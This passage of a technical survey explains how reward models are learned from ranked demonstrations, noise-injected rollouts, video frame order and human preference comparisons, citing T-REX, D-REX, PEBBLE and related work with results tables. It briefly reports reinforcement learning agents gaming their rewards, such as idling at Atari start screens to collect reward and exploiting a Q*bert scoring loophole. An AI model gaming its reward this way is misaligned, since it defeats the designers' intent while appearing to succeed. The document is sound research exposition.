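T-REX came with experiments but no theory of when it should work. Three of its four inventors provided one a few months later. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, assume that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. They prove that the new policy beats the demonstrator on average if

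*J*(best) − *J*(demonstrator) > *d* + 2*e* / (1 − γ)

Here *J* is the expected return under the true reward, and *e* is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. The term *d* is the largest difference between the new policy's feature expectations and those of the best possible policy.

Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. Suppose reinforcement learning works so well that *d* is zero. If the best policy earns 100 and the demonstrator earns 60, any error below 0.2 per state guarantees an improvement. A better demonstrator is much harder to beat. If it earns 98, the error has to stay below 0.01.

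Nobody can check this condition in practice, since doing so requires the true reward. It is also stricter than necessary, because it assumes the largest error in every state the agent visits. But it explains why the accuracy of the learned reward matters so much, and Brown and colleagues argue that rankings make that reward more accurate than expert demonstrations alone do.

In an example similar to the one in their proof, a robot can go left to a charging station, straight into an empty corridor, or right, down a flight of stairs that will wreck it. An expert always goes left. A reward of 1 for the charger and 0 for the other two places explains everything the expert does. But if the way to the charger is blocked, a robot with this reward has no reason to prefer the corridor to the stairs. A ranking of all three outcomes would show that the corridor is better than the stairs.

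Each comparison generally rules out some of the possible weights. In the driving example from the previous section, one feature counts seconds in the right-hand lane and another counts seconds of tailgating. Suppose one trip has 50 seconds in the right-hand lane and no tailgating, and another has 60 seconds in the right-hand lane and 12 of tailgating. A judge who prefers the first trip rules out all weights under which ten extra seconds in the right-hand lane make up for twelve seconds of tailgating. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies never leaves more possible weights than knowing the best policy does, and may leave far fewer.

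They also estimate how quickly the possibilities shrink. If the comparisons are random, each one removes about half of the wrong weights that remain. Removing *x* percent of them then takes

*k* = log₂[1 / (1 − *x*/100)]

comparisons, or about seven for 99 percent and ten for 99.9 percent.

Real rankings are less informative than this formula suggests, because their comparisons are not random. Twelve ranked games give 66 pairs, but the eleven pairs of neighbours imply all the others. For example, if the second game is better than the first and the third is better than the second, the third must be better than the first. Segments add new comparisons, but their labels are less reliable.

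A ranking also doesn't show how much better one option is than another. In the robot example, the ranking puts the corridor above the stairs but doesn't show that the stairs are a disaster. If the labels never contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between predicted returns widen, so the final size of a gap depends partly on when training stops.

More recent theory is less favourable to rankings. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out that beating the demonstrator is a weaker result than finding a reward under which the best behaviour is optimal. They construct datasets in which the demonstrators, or a mixture of them, are arbitrarily close to optimal. Under a reward fitted to these datasets with the Bradley-Terry loss, the best behaviour still scores lower than some alternative by at least a fixed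 amount. The datasets were specially built, so they don't show how often this happens.

Kim and colleagues also note that two demonstrators can't be strictly ranked when they are equally good but at different tasks. Their method instead asks for a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. Someone has to supply that limit, which may be harder than ranking the demonstrators.

### Ranking by the order of learning

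All of this assumes that a ranking exists. Brown and colleagues tried to do without a judge by ranking a learning agent's runs in the order it produced them, assuming that later runs were better. For Hopper and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, T-REX did about as well with this ranking as with the true one in most tests. In one test, HalfCheetah travelled 51 units with the order of learning and 47 with the true ranking, while the best demonstration reached 12.5.

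However, the learning agents had trained on the true reward, so somebody had already written the reward that T-REX was supposed to replace. A person practising a new skill could provide the same kind of sequence without a written reward, but people have bad days and reach plateaus, and the experiment did not include human learners. The assumption that later runs are better also fails if the learner picks up a bad habit partway through, because every later run would still count as an improvement.

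### Ranking by added noise

The 2019 follow-up to T-REX presented both the theory of when a policy trained on a learned reward can beat the demonstrator and a method called D-REX, or Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation, which makes worse demonstrations on purpose. Brown and colleagues first train a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions, which is called *behavioural cloning*. They then replace some of the copy's actions with random ones. In the Atari tests, they recorded 20 games at each of five noise levels, with 2, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of actions chosen at random. Games with less noise rank higher, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking.

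Anything the demonstrator does on purpose should become rarer as the noise in the copy's actions increases. If the copy picks the right action 60 percent of the time and a random action is almost never right, making half the actions random leaves the copy right about 30 percent of the time. Things that are equally common at every noise level probably don't matter for the task.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. For the seven Atari games, the table compares D-REX with an agent whose only reward was 1 point for every step it survived.

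| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The last column shows that a reward for mere survival also beats the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Both T-REX and D-REX scale the learned Atari reward to between 0 and 1 before training the agent, so every extra step adds reward even if the network has learned little. Brown and colleagues ran this comparison to check whether the learned reward was only a survival bonus. It clearly contains more than that, since D-REX scores higher in six of the seven games, and in Enduro and Seaquest an agent rewarded only for survival scores almost nothing. The Q*bert score is weak evidence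 for another reason, since the agent exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points.

The researchers also had to add some knowledge of the games, because agents sometimes sat at the start screen collecting a small reward at every step and never played. They recorded four runs in which the player does nothing and ranked them below everything else. They acknowledge that this encodes domain knowledge, and that doing nothing might be the best choice in a very risky task.

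To test the main assumption, Brown and colleagues measured how the copied policies performed as they added noise. On average, performance fell almost steadily in all nine tasks until it reached the level of random play. But a policy with no noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player must press a button to release a new ball, and a copy that never did so would wait forever. A little randomness makes it press the button eventually, so they set the lowest noise level at 2 percent.

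The reasoning behind D-REX also has a gap that these tests don't cover. Adding noise makes all of the demonstrator's habits rarer, including its faults. If a robot always limps in the demonstrations, the limp will be most regular in the runs with the least noise, and the learned reward is likely to favour it. A human judge who has seen both a limping and an even gait could rank the even one higher.

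Equal increases in noise also don't lower quality by equal amounts. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, point out that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so it would treat runs with 0, 1 and 100 percent noise exactly like runs with 0, 50 and 100 percent, although 1 percent noise may hardly matter. Their method estimates the relationship between noise and performance by fitting a four-parameter S-shaped curve, as *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) describes. This recovers some information about the size of the differences, but the designer has to assume the shape of the curve.

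According to *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), performance in more complex tasks may not fall steadily as noise increases. The paper instead proposes estimating each demonstrator's skill from the data.

### When a player can lose ground

The rule that the better segment must start no earlier than the worse one causes problems in games against an opponent. *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025) studies capture-the-flag between teams of small robot boats. If a team loses one noisy game by two captures and another by four, D-REX ranks a segment from the end of the first game, when the team is already behind, above a segment from the start of the second, when the score is still level. The learned reward therefore may not fall when a team loses its advantage.

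Crowley and colleagues compare whole games instead, keeping one time step in forty to save computation. They discard any pair in which the ranking by noise contradicts the score. They also add a loss that trains the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start of any game, and lower at the end of a lost game. In simulation, the resulting reward rose when a team captured a flag and fell when its opponents did, while the D-REX reward was too noisy to show either clearly.

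These changes reintroduce task knowledge. The designer has to define a score and decide what counts as winning, which comes close to writing a sparse reward. The demonstrators also chose among seven ready-made behaviours, such as attacking, guarding and retreating. A policy that copied these choices won 99 of 100 simulated games, while one that copied the underlying steering commands won two.

The boats also played three real games on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one. They ran the copied policy, not one trained on the learned reward. The experiments therefore show that the reward follows the state of the game, but not yet that an agent can learn to play better from it.

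### Ranking the frames of a video

The frames of a single good demonstration can also be ranked. In a video of someone opening a drawer, later frames are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of frames from the same video and treats the later frame as the better one. Nobody has to rank the videos or record the robot's actions.

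The network gives each frame *s* a score *u*(*s*), and the probability that this frame is further along than the start, whose score they set to zero, is

*p*(*s*) = 1 / [1 + exp(−*u*(*s*))]

A frame like those at the start gets a probability of 0.5, and a frame with a score of 3 gets 0.95. The logarithm of this probability could serve as the reward by itself, but the network was trained only on successful videos and may give high scores to situations that never occur in them. In a simple maze, Yang and colleagues found high values in areas that no demonstration had visited, and moving towards the highest values didn't always lead to the goal.

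They therefore add a classifier *D*, much like the discriminator in adversarial imitation, that learns to tell the videos from the robot's own behaviour:

*r*(*s*) = log *p*(*s*) + α[log *D*(*s*) − log(1 − *D*(*s*))]

If *D* is 0.5, the second part is zero. If the state looks unlike the videos and *D* is 0.1, the second part is −2.2α. With α set to 1, this penalty outweighs the 0.69 the robot could gain by progressing from the start to the end of the task.

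A real robot arm learned all six tasks with this reward, and the harder ones took less than two hours of practice each. With GAIL, which has a classifier but no ranking, the arm failed to learn three of the tasks and left 60 percent of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. In simulation, *Rank2Reward* clearly beat the other methods on four of eight tasks, but a method that matches whole trajectories did better at pushing an object and opening a door.

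Both kinds of ranking use the same loss, but they need opposite kinds of data. T-REX can learn from bad demonstrations if some are worse than others. Yang and colleagues assume that every demonstration is optimal and makes steady progress, so a video of someone fumbling with the drawer would train the network to score fumbling as progress. Their classifier also keeps the robot close to what the videos show, which limits how far it can improve on them. Because the classifier keeps training alongside the policy, the method also has some of the instability of adversarial methods.

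Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, use the amount of time between frames as well as their order. For frames number *i* and *j* in a video of *T* frames, their network learns to predict

(*j* − *i*) / (*T* − 1)

In a video of 101 frames, moving ten frames forward counts as a distance of 0.1 and moving ten frames back counts as −0.1. The robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance between its previous view and its current one. Pairs of frames in reverse order give the network something like examples of failure, although the videos contain none. When Liu and colleagues left out these pairs, the network rewarded failed grasps too highly.

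Liu and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated tasks with a robot arm, adding a signal for success to the learned reward. On nine of the tasks, the method learned faster and succeeded more often than all competing learned rewards, including *Rank2Reward*. It also beat the benchmark's hand-written reward on nine. But the 100 videos for each task came from programmed controllers that could already do the task. In a separate test on three tasks, they used one such video and 20 videos of people doing the task by hand. This combination worked much better than either source alone, so human videos can replace many of the robot's own.

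Learning from time order produces misleading rewards when a task requires going back. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches towards a drawer, puts something in it and pulls back through the same position. In a sequence of six frames, this position occurs once when the goal is four steps away and once when it is one step away. A network given one image at a time cannot distinguish the two visits and will estimate a distance of about 2.5 for both. If the reward is the drop in estimated distance, the robot loses 0.5 when it correctly moves on from the first visit, because the estimate rises from 2.5 to 3. It loses another 0.5 when it correctly returns, because the estimate rises from 2 to 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames, so that it can distinguish a hand reaching in from one pulling back.

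*Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes two other recent methods that refine what counts as progress. One learns to recognise separate stages of a task, and the other measures progress against the robot's own successful attempts.

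## How much human judgment does a learned reward need?

T-REX finishes its reward before the new agent starts training, so nobody can correct the reward when the agent reaches situations that the recordings don't cover. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, collected judgments while the agent was still learning. Their method runs three processes at once:

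1. The agent acts in a simulator and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model supplying the reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's runs and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The reward model trains on the answers so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss, and the agent continues with the new version.

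The first clips show an untrained agent moving at random. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage, and comparisons became less frequent as training went on. Collecting all the comparisons at the start doesn't work well. When Christiano and colleagues tried this on Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys.

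Most of the judges were contractors, who took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. For each of eight simulated robots, a person made 700 comparisons, which takes 35 to 60 minutes at that speed. Each of seven Atari games needed 5,500 comparisons, or about five hours. The clips covered less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with a *simulated judge*, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers were usually between half as useful and just as useful as simulated ones, depending on the task. In Atari, human answers often did about as well as a set of simulated answers 40 percent smaller. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert with human judges, perhaps because short clips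 of that game are confusing. These comparisons are rough because each robot result with a human judge comes from a single run.

The length of the clips affects how much a person can judge in an hour. With single frames, the method needed many more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. A viewer needs a moment to work out what is going on, and after that the viewing time grows with the length of the clip. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips that were long enough for viewing time to grow with length.

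They also tried to ask only useful questions. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. If the models put the chance that the left clip is better at 90, 50 and 10 percent, the answer will correct at least one of them, whereas it will probably change little if all three put the chance at 90 percent. But on some tasks, random pairs worked better.

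### A backflip in under an hour

The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot learned it from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the robot gained about 70 hours of experience in a simulator that ran much faster than real time.

The team also spent two hours writing a reward for the same task by hand:

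*r* = *b*(1 + 0.3*h* + 0.1*p* + 0.05*s*)

Here *b* is the speed of backward rotation, *h* is the robot's height, *p* measures how hard the motors push in the direction the joints are moving, and *s* is the speed of sliding backwards. This reward also produced a backflip, but OpenAI calls the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained by feedback.

On this task, feedback took less than half as much of a person's time as writing a formula. But this is a single task, and the researchers who developed the feedback method also gave the feedback, wrote the competing formula and compared the results. The hour doesn't include building the system that collects the comparisons, though a team has to do that only once. The 70 hours of experience matter more outside a simulator, because a real robot would need almost three days of continuous practice, which would probably cost far more than the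 judge's hour.

### Getting more from each comparison

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons in two ways. The first was to reuse old experience. Christiano and colleagues had used learning algorithms that discard each batch of experience after learning from it, because these cope better with a changing reward. But they need a lot of experience, and the judge has to keep answering questions while the agent collects it. PEBBLE uses an algorithm that stores every step and learns from it repeatedly.

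The stored rewards soon go out of date. Suppose an early reward model gives 0.8 to a step in which the robot lunges forward, and later comparisons show that the lunge leads to a fall. The new model gives that step 0.1, but the agent would still learn from the stored 0.8. PEBBLE therefore recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the model changes. This needs no extra human judgments, but *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) considers the computation required to be the method's main limitation.

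The second way was to make the first questions easier to answer. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person can't say which of two twitches is closer to a walk. PEBBLE first lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

*r* = log(distance from the current state to its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited)

The first clips then show a variety of movements. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) instead started from human demonstrations, which require someone able to provide them.

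With 1,400 answers from a simulated judge, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The earlier method received up to 2,100 answers but performed worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward.

In separate tests, the researchers did the judging themselves, spending at most an hour per task. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, while a paper four years earlier had used 900. Both papers show the flips on video without measuring them, so it isn't clear whether the flips are equally good. A four-legged robot learned from 200 comparisons to wave a front leg. A two-legged robot learned from another 200 to walk on both legs, after the benchmark's hand-written reward had given full marks to a robot that used only one.

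Lee and colleagues found that asking about uncertain pairs helped the four-legged robot but made no difference on simpler ones. A pair can also be uncertain because it is hard to judge, for example when a robot arm barely moves in either clip. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs in which the robot's hand moves a lot, and in different directions. It also rewards the robot for visiting states that are common in the preferred clips but that it has rarely visited. Adding both ideas to PEBBLE raised average success on six simulated arm tasks from 53 to 86 percent. But the judge in these tests was a program, for which every pair is equally easy, so the tests don't show whether people would answer faster or make fewer mistakes.

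An algorithm can also produce some of the answers. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a method that uses the reward model to label new pairs when its confidence is high, and crops clips a person has already judged to make extra examples. This saves the judge's time, but the reward model's confident mistakes can end up in its own training data.

### Judges that never make mistakes

Researchers use simulated judges because testing a method takes many runs. PEBBLE's walking and running results average ten runs on each of three tasks. With 1,400 comparisons per run at four seconds each, a person would need about 47 hours to judge all 30 runs. A simulated judge answers instantly, but it needs the true reward, which the method is supposed to work without.

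It also never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore compared a perfect simulated judge with five less perfect ones:

- One chooses at random, with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model.
- One gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.
- One skips pairs in which neither clip shows anything good.
- One calls nearly equal clips a tie.
- One pays more attention to the end of a clip, so that an event ten steps before the end counts for only about 35 percent as much as one at the end.

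Both PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method often did poorly with the two judges that gave wrong answers. Ties and skipped pairs did not have this effect, and on the four-legged robot they worked better than forcing a choice every time. An interface that lets people decline to choose may therefore be better than one that requires an answer.

The 10 percent error rate is not especially pessimistic, since the crowd workers' majority answers in T-REX's Atari tests were wrong more often than that in every game. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for such errors by assuming that people answer at random one time in ten. A count of answers from a perfect judge therefore shows how much information the algorithm needs, but a person may have to answer more questions to provide it.

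Most of the evidence still comes from simulated judges. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most robotics research on human preferences uses a known reward instead of human judges because of the cost.

### Counts in 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods need fewer comparisons because they start with a rough reward. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, add two parts:

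*r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*₀(*s*, *a*) + *r*′(*s*, *a*)

The first part, *r*₀, is available before training. It can be an engineer's guess, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations. For a robot arm, the engineer's guess was the negative sum of the gripper's distance from the object and the object's distance from its goal. The second part, *r*′, is a neural network that learns from comparisons how to correct the first.

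Keeping the two parts separate was important. On a button-pressing task, the researchers first learned a reward from demonstrations. Success stalled at 20 percent when they retrained that network on comparisons, but reached 100 percent when they left it unchanged and trained a separate correction.

The main tests used a simulated judge. Policies trained in simulation also worked on a real Franka arm.

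*CLARIFY* (2025), which tries to avoid ambiguous pairs, used 20 to 100 human comparisons of 1.5-second clips per run. The judges were the researchers, who knew the tasks well.

| Study | Task | Answers from a simulated judge | Answers from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Each of eight simulated robots | 350 to 1,400 | 700 |
| | Each of seven Atari games | Up to 5,500 | 5,500 |
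| | Backflip | None | 900 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | 200, for a natural walk |
| | Backflip | None | 50 |
| Cao and colleagues | Two-legged walking | 500 | None |
| | Four-legged walking | 1,000 | None |
| *CLARIFY* | Simulated robot arm | Not comparable | 20 to 100 |

The number of judgments used to learn a reward has fallen, but among studies with human judges, the lowest counts come from researchers judging their own systems. The table does not show that an untrained person could teach a robot a backflip with 50 answers.

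The number of answers also doesn't show how long each one takes to give. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no rating is quick to give but holds so little information that the robot needs more of them. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) compares methods by minutes of feedback instead. Comparisons took longer to give than simple labels, but after 20 minutes of feedback, agents trained on comparisons were considerably better. However, plain comparisons had no obvious effect on the agents' safety, perhaps because they don't specify a safety requirement.

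To judge a real robot, people have to watch whole attempts at a task. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), judges watched pairs of videos of a robot doing tasks such as folding shorts, and compared each pair on several criteria. This took less time per label because judges gave several answers after watching each pair once. For some tasks, the judges named the criteria themselves.

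Other real-robot methods still need someone who can operate the robot. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) starts each of five tasks with 20 demonstrations, and a person then spends an hour or two beside the robot, taking over when it goes wrong. Training took 63 minutes on average, compared with 81 for an earlier method of this kind. On the hardest task, an assembly, the robot succeeded 62.5 percent of the time after about two hours, against 10 percent with the earlier method.

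In character animation, researchers often collect human judgments once and use them for many motions. *HumanTracker* (2026) describes MotionCritic, which learns a general measure of motion quality from a dataset of human judgments. *MotionRL* (2024) uses existing models of human perception, with no new labels, to train a system that turns text into movement. The paper acknowledges that better quality would require more human annotation.

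### One reward for many tasks

In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to reuse a reward in robotics. They trained simulated robot hands, mostly in pairs, on tasks such as opening doors and throwing and catching objects. Hand-written rewards already defined success, but the hands often moved unnaturally, with twisted or overstretched fingers.

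Five people watched pairs of recorded attempts and chose the more human-like one. They made 1,000 comparisons in each of four rounds, at 10 to 20 seconds each, for a total of 11 to 22 hours. After each round, the researchers added the learned reward to the task rewards and trained the hands further.

The reward model receives only the hand's joint angles and the commands to its joints. Its inputs don't include whether the hand is holding a pen or a bottle, so the same model can score every task. The researchers started with 20 tasks and dropped three that the hands couldn't learn.

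One round of comparisons had little effect. The judges preferred the retrained hands in 25 percent of trials and the original hands in 22 percent, and were unsure about the rest. After four rounds, the figures were 36 and 13 percent. On four tasks that had provided no comparisons, they were 25 and 13 percent, so some of what the model had learned carried over.

The researchers also tried to make the movements smoother with hand-written penalties on torque and energy. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts on four tasks.

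| Task | Task reward only | With the learned reward | With hand-written penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing and catching | 74 | 62 | 63 |
| Handing over an object | 83 | 79 | 78 |
| Twisting off a bottle cap | 63 | 58 | 0 |
| Taking the cap off a pen | 66 | 78 | 38 |
| Average | 71 | 69 | 45 |

The penalties reduced average success by 26 percentage points, compared with 2 for the learned reward. More than half of the 26-point drop came from the bottle cap task. The penalties made the fingers so stiff that they stayed almost straight, and the hand could no longer twist the cap. On the first two tasks, the learned reward and the penalties did about equally well.

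This is weaker evidence against hand-written rewards than the averages suggest. Ding and colleagues set the two penalty weights at fixed fractions of each task's reward, and a designer who saw the stiff fingers would probably have lowered them for the bottle task. The learned reward also reduced average success across all 17 training tasks from 55 to 47 percent, and it needed its own weight to set how much human-like movement counted relative to finishing the task.

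### Photographs and yes-or-no answers

For many tasks, people care about the result and not how the robot moves. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) taught a real robot arm three such tasks using only camera images: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf.

For each task, a person provided 80 images of success. A classifier learned to distinguish these from what the robot's camera saw during training, and the robot earned more reward the more its view looked like success. Every few hundred steps, the system picked the recent image that the classifier rated most likely to show success and asked the person whether it did. If the person said yes, the system added the image to the examples of success. Otherwise nothing changed, because the classifier already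 treated the robot's own images as failures.

Singh and colleagues query the images most likely to show success, whereas PEBBLE queries the most uncertain cases. They explain that a robot mostly fails, so questions about other images would rarely turn up a new example of success. The robot also seeks out the states that the classifier scores highly, so the classifier's mistakes do the most harm there.

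| Task | Yes-or-no questions | Practice on the real robot | Success with questions | Success with the 80 images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 0% |
| Cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from ten attempts. The questions improved the results on two of the three tasks, and 75 answers take less than 13 minutes even at ten seconds each. The photographs may well take longer, because someone first has to arrange the mug or the cloth by hand.

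The images also avoid the need for extra sensors. An engineer writing a reward for the cloth task would need some way to measure how the cloth hangs. When the researchers tried a simple formula based on the distance between the robot's hand and its goal, the hand went to the right place but didn't drape the cloth.

A photograph of success doesn't show how the robot should move, though. If the robot slams the book into the slot, the final image may look just as good. Comparing clips can correct this fault, since the judge sees the movement.

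### Which costs return with each task?

The table compares what four of these projects needed from people and machines. The figures for PEBBLE are for its tests with human judges.

| | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Ding and colleagues, hands | Singh and colleagues, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's time | About 5 hours per game | At most 1 hour per task | 11 to 22 hours for all tasks | 25 to 75 quick answers per task, plus 80 photographs |
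| Behaviour to judge | Short clips from training | One-second clips from training | About 24,600 recorded attempts to draw on | Single images from training |
| Computation | About a day per game | Training, plus recalculating stored rewards | Ten policies per task, retrained each round | Training during 1.5 to 4 hours of practice |
| Judge's expertise | Contractors who had played for five minutes | The researchers | Five recruits after a brief introduction | Able to recognise success |
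| Needed for a new task | New comparisons and training | New comparisons and training | A task reward and training | New photographs, answers and training |

A team can reuse the software for showing clips and collecting answers across tasks. With most methods, though, people have to judge new clips for each task, because a reward for backflips can't evaluate a walk. Training also starts again, as it would with a hand-written reward. The judge has to be available during training, since the useful questions depend on what the agent has just learned to do. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose collecting questions in batches so that several people can answer at the same time, which shortens the wait even when the number of questions stays the same.

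Whether it is worth reducing the number of answers further depends on the project's other costs. For one Atari game in 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for five hours of judging at the American minimum wage. They concluded that further savings in judging would soon matter less, because computing already cost nearly as much. With a physical robot, hours of practice and supervision can easily cost more than either computing or judging.

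Only the hands project avoided new judgments for a new task, and only for the style of movement. Someone still had to write the reward for success, and the researchers had to train the hands again. The model also works for only one design of hand, because its inputs are that hand's 24 joint angles and the commands to its 20 powered joints. A hand with a different number of fingers would need a new model and probably new comparisons.

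## What prior knowledge does a learned reward still rest on?

Learning a reward from preferences still requires someone to choose what the reward model can observe, and the algorithm needs an assumption about how the judge's answers depend on the reward. Researchers often present preferences as a way to do without knowledge of the task, and Verma and Metcalf (2024) write in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* that the approach doesn't require domain expertise. This is mostly true for the judge, since contractors who had played an Atari game for five minutes could compare clips of it.

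### Features, distances and starting states

In 2017, most preference methods needed considerable task knowledge before the first comparison. The usual approach scored a trajectory as a weighted sum of features chosen by a person, as Abbeel and Ng had done with demonstrations. Wirth and colleagues noted that choosing features beforehand shifts the problem to the user. One chess program learned to evaluate positions from 2.12 million preferences, which its designers derived from annotations in databases of professional games. It approached the performance of a near-optimal hand-written evaluation, but it relied on 15 features that someone had picked in advance.

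Another early method needed a *distance measure*, a formula for how much two trajectories differ. It rated a policy highly if the policy's trajectories were closer to those the judge preferred than to those the judge rejected. The method used straight-line distance between states, which can be misleading for a robot with many joints. For example, a robot that walks well but half a stride out of step with the preferred clip is, by this measure, far from the clip at every moment.

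Most methods also compared only trajectories that began in the same state. Otherwise, the judge might prefer a trajectory because it started in a better state, rather than because the agent acted better. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could separate these two reasons.

Deep networks removed the need for hand-designed features and distance measures. Christiano and colleagues' reward model learns its own features from the robot's readings or the game's screen, and it needs no distance measure because it compares predicted returns. But this approach required more data. Earlier methods typically needed 5 to 40 preferences on simple standard problems such as balancing a pole, while Christiano and colleagues used hundreds for each simulated robot, though their tasks were also harder.

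The designer still chooses the network's inputs. For example, T-REX's inventors covered up the game score. Starting states also remain a problem, because clips from the middle of a run rarely begin in the same state and the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for where they begin.

These networks also score each step separately and add up the scores. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some orderings of trajectories can't come from any reward of this kind. Suppose a robot has to pass two obstacles, and the judge wants it to pass both on the same side. Left-left and right-right should each score higher than left-right and right-left. But together the two matching runs contain the same four choices as the two mixed runs, so both pairs have the same total reward, and the matching runs can't both score higher than the mixed ones. The designer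 can fix this by adding the side of the first obstacle to the state, but has to know that it matters.

### Goals or mistakes?

Even with the right inputs and unlimited data, many rewards can explain the same behaviour. The most extreme is the all-zero reward, which makes any behaviour optimal, as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000. Abbeel and Ng rule out the all-zero reward in their algorithm by assuming that the expert outscores other policies. The maximum entropy model rules it out with the assumption that people choose better paths more often.

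Both solutions assume something about how people turn goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link the *planner*. An observer sees only the behaviour, which depends on the reward and the planner together. If a person steering a robot arm always goes around a vase, for example, at least four explanations fit:

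| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Breaking the vase is bad | Chooses good actions |
| Breaking the vase is good | Chooses the worst possible actions |
| Zero for everything | Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each movement the person actually makes, 0 for any other | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reward |

Watching the person in more rooms with more vases would not show which explanation is correct, because each can be extended to fit the new behaviour.

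Preferring the simplest explanation is likely to favour the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The last two explanations in the table add almost nothing to that, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The second explanation reverses the first twice, which takes only a little extra code. A realistic account of someone's goals, biases and lapses is likely to be longer than the last two. The argument isn't a full proof, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

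They conclude that an algorithm needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. Most robotics methods assume that mistakes are random. That assumption rules out the person who wants to break the vase and always fails, but it also makes any consistent mistake look like a preference, such as every taxi driver overlooking the same side street. Comparisons depend on a similar assumption. A judge who always picked the clip they liked less would produce the same data as a judge with the opposite taste who always picked the one they liked more.

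### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much the reward could still change without changing the data, even if the data are unlimited and the assumption about the person is correct. The table leaves out changes to the reward for events that can't happen. "Random mistakes" means that the person may make a worse choice, but the worse the choice, the less likely it is.

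| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations without mistakes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the person visits |
| Demonstrations with random mistakes | Adding a potential-based term, or moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average |
| Comparisons of whole runs, with random mistakes | Adding a potential-based term, if the potential is the same in every starting state |
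| Comparisons of segments of any length, with random mistakes | None |
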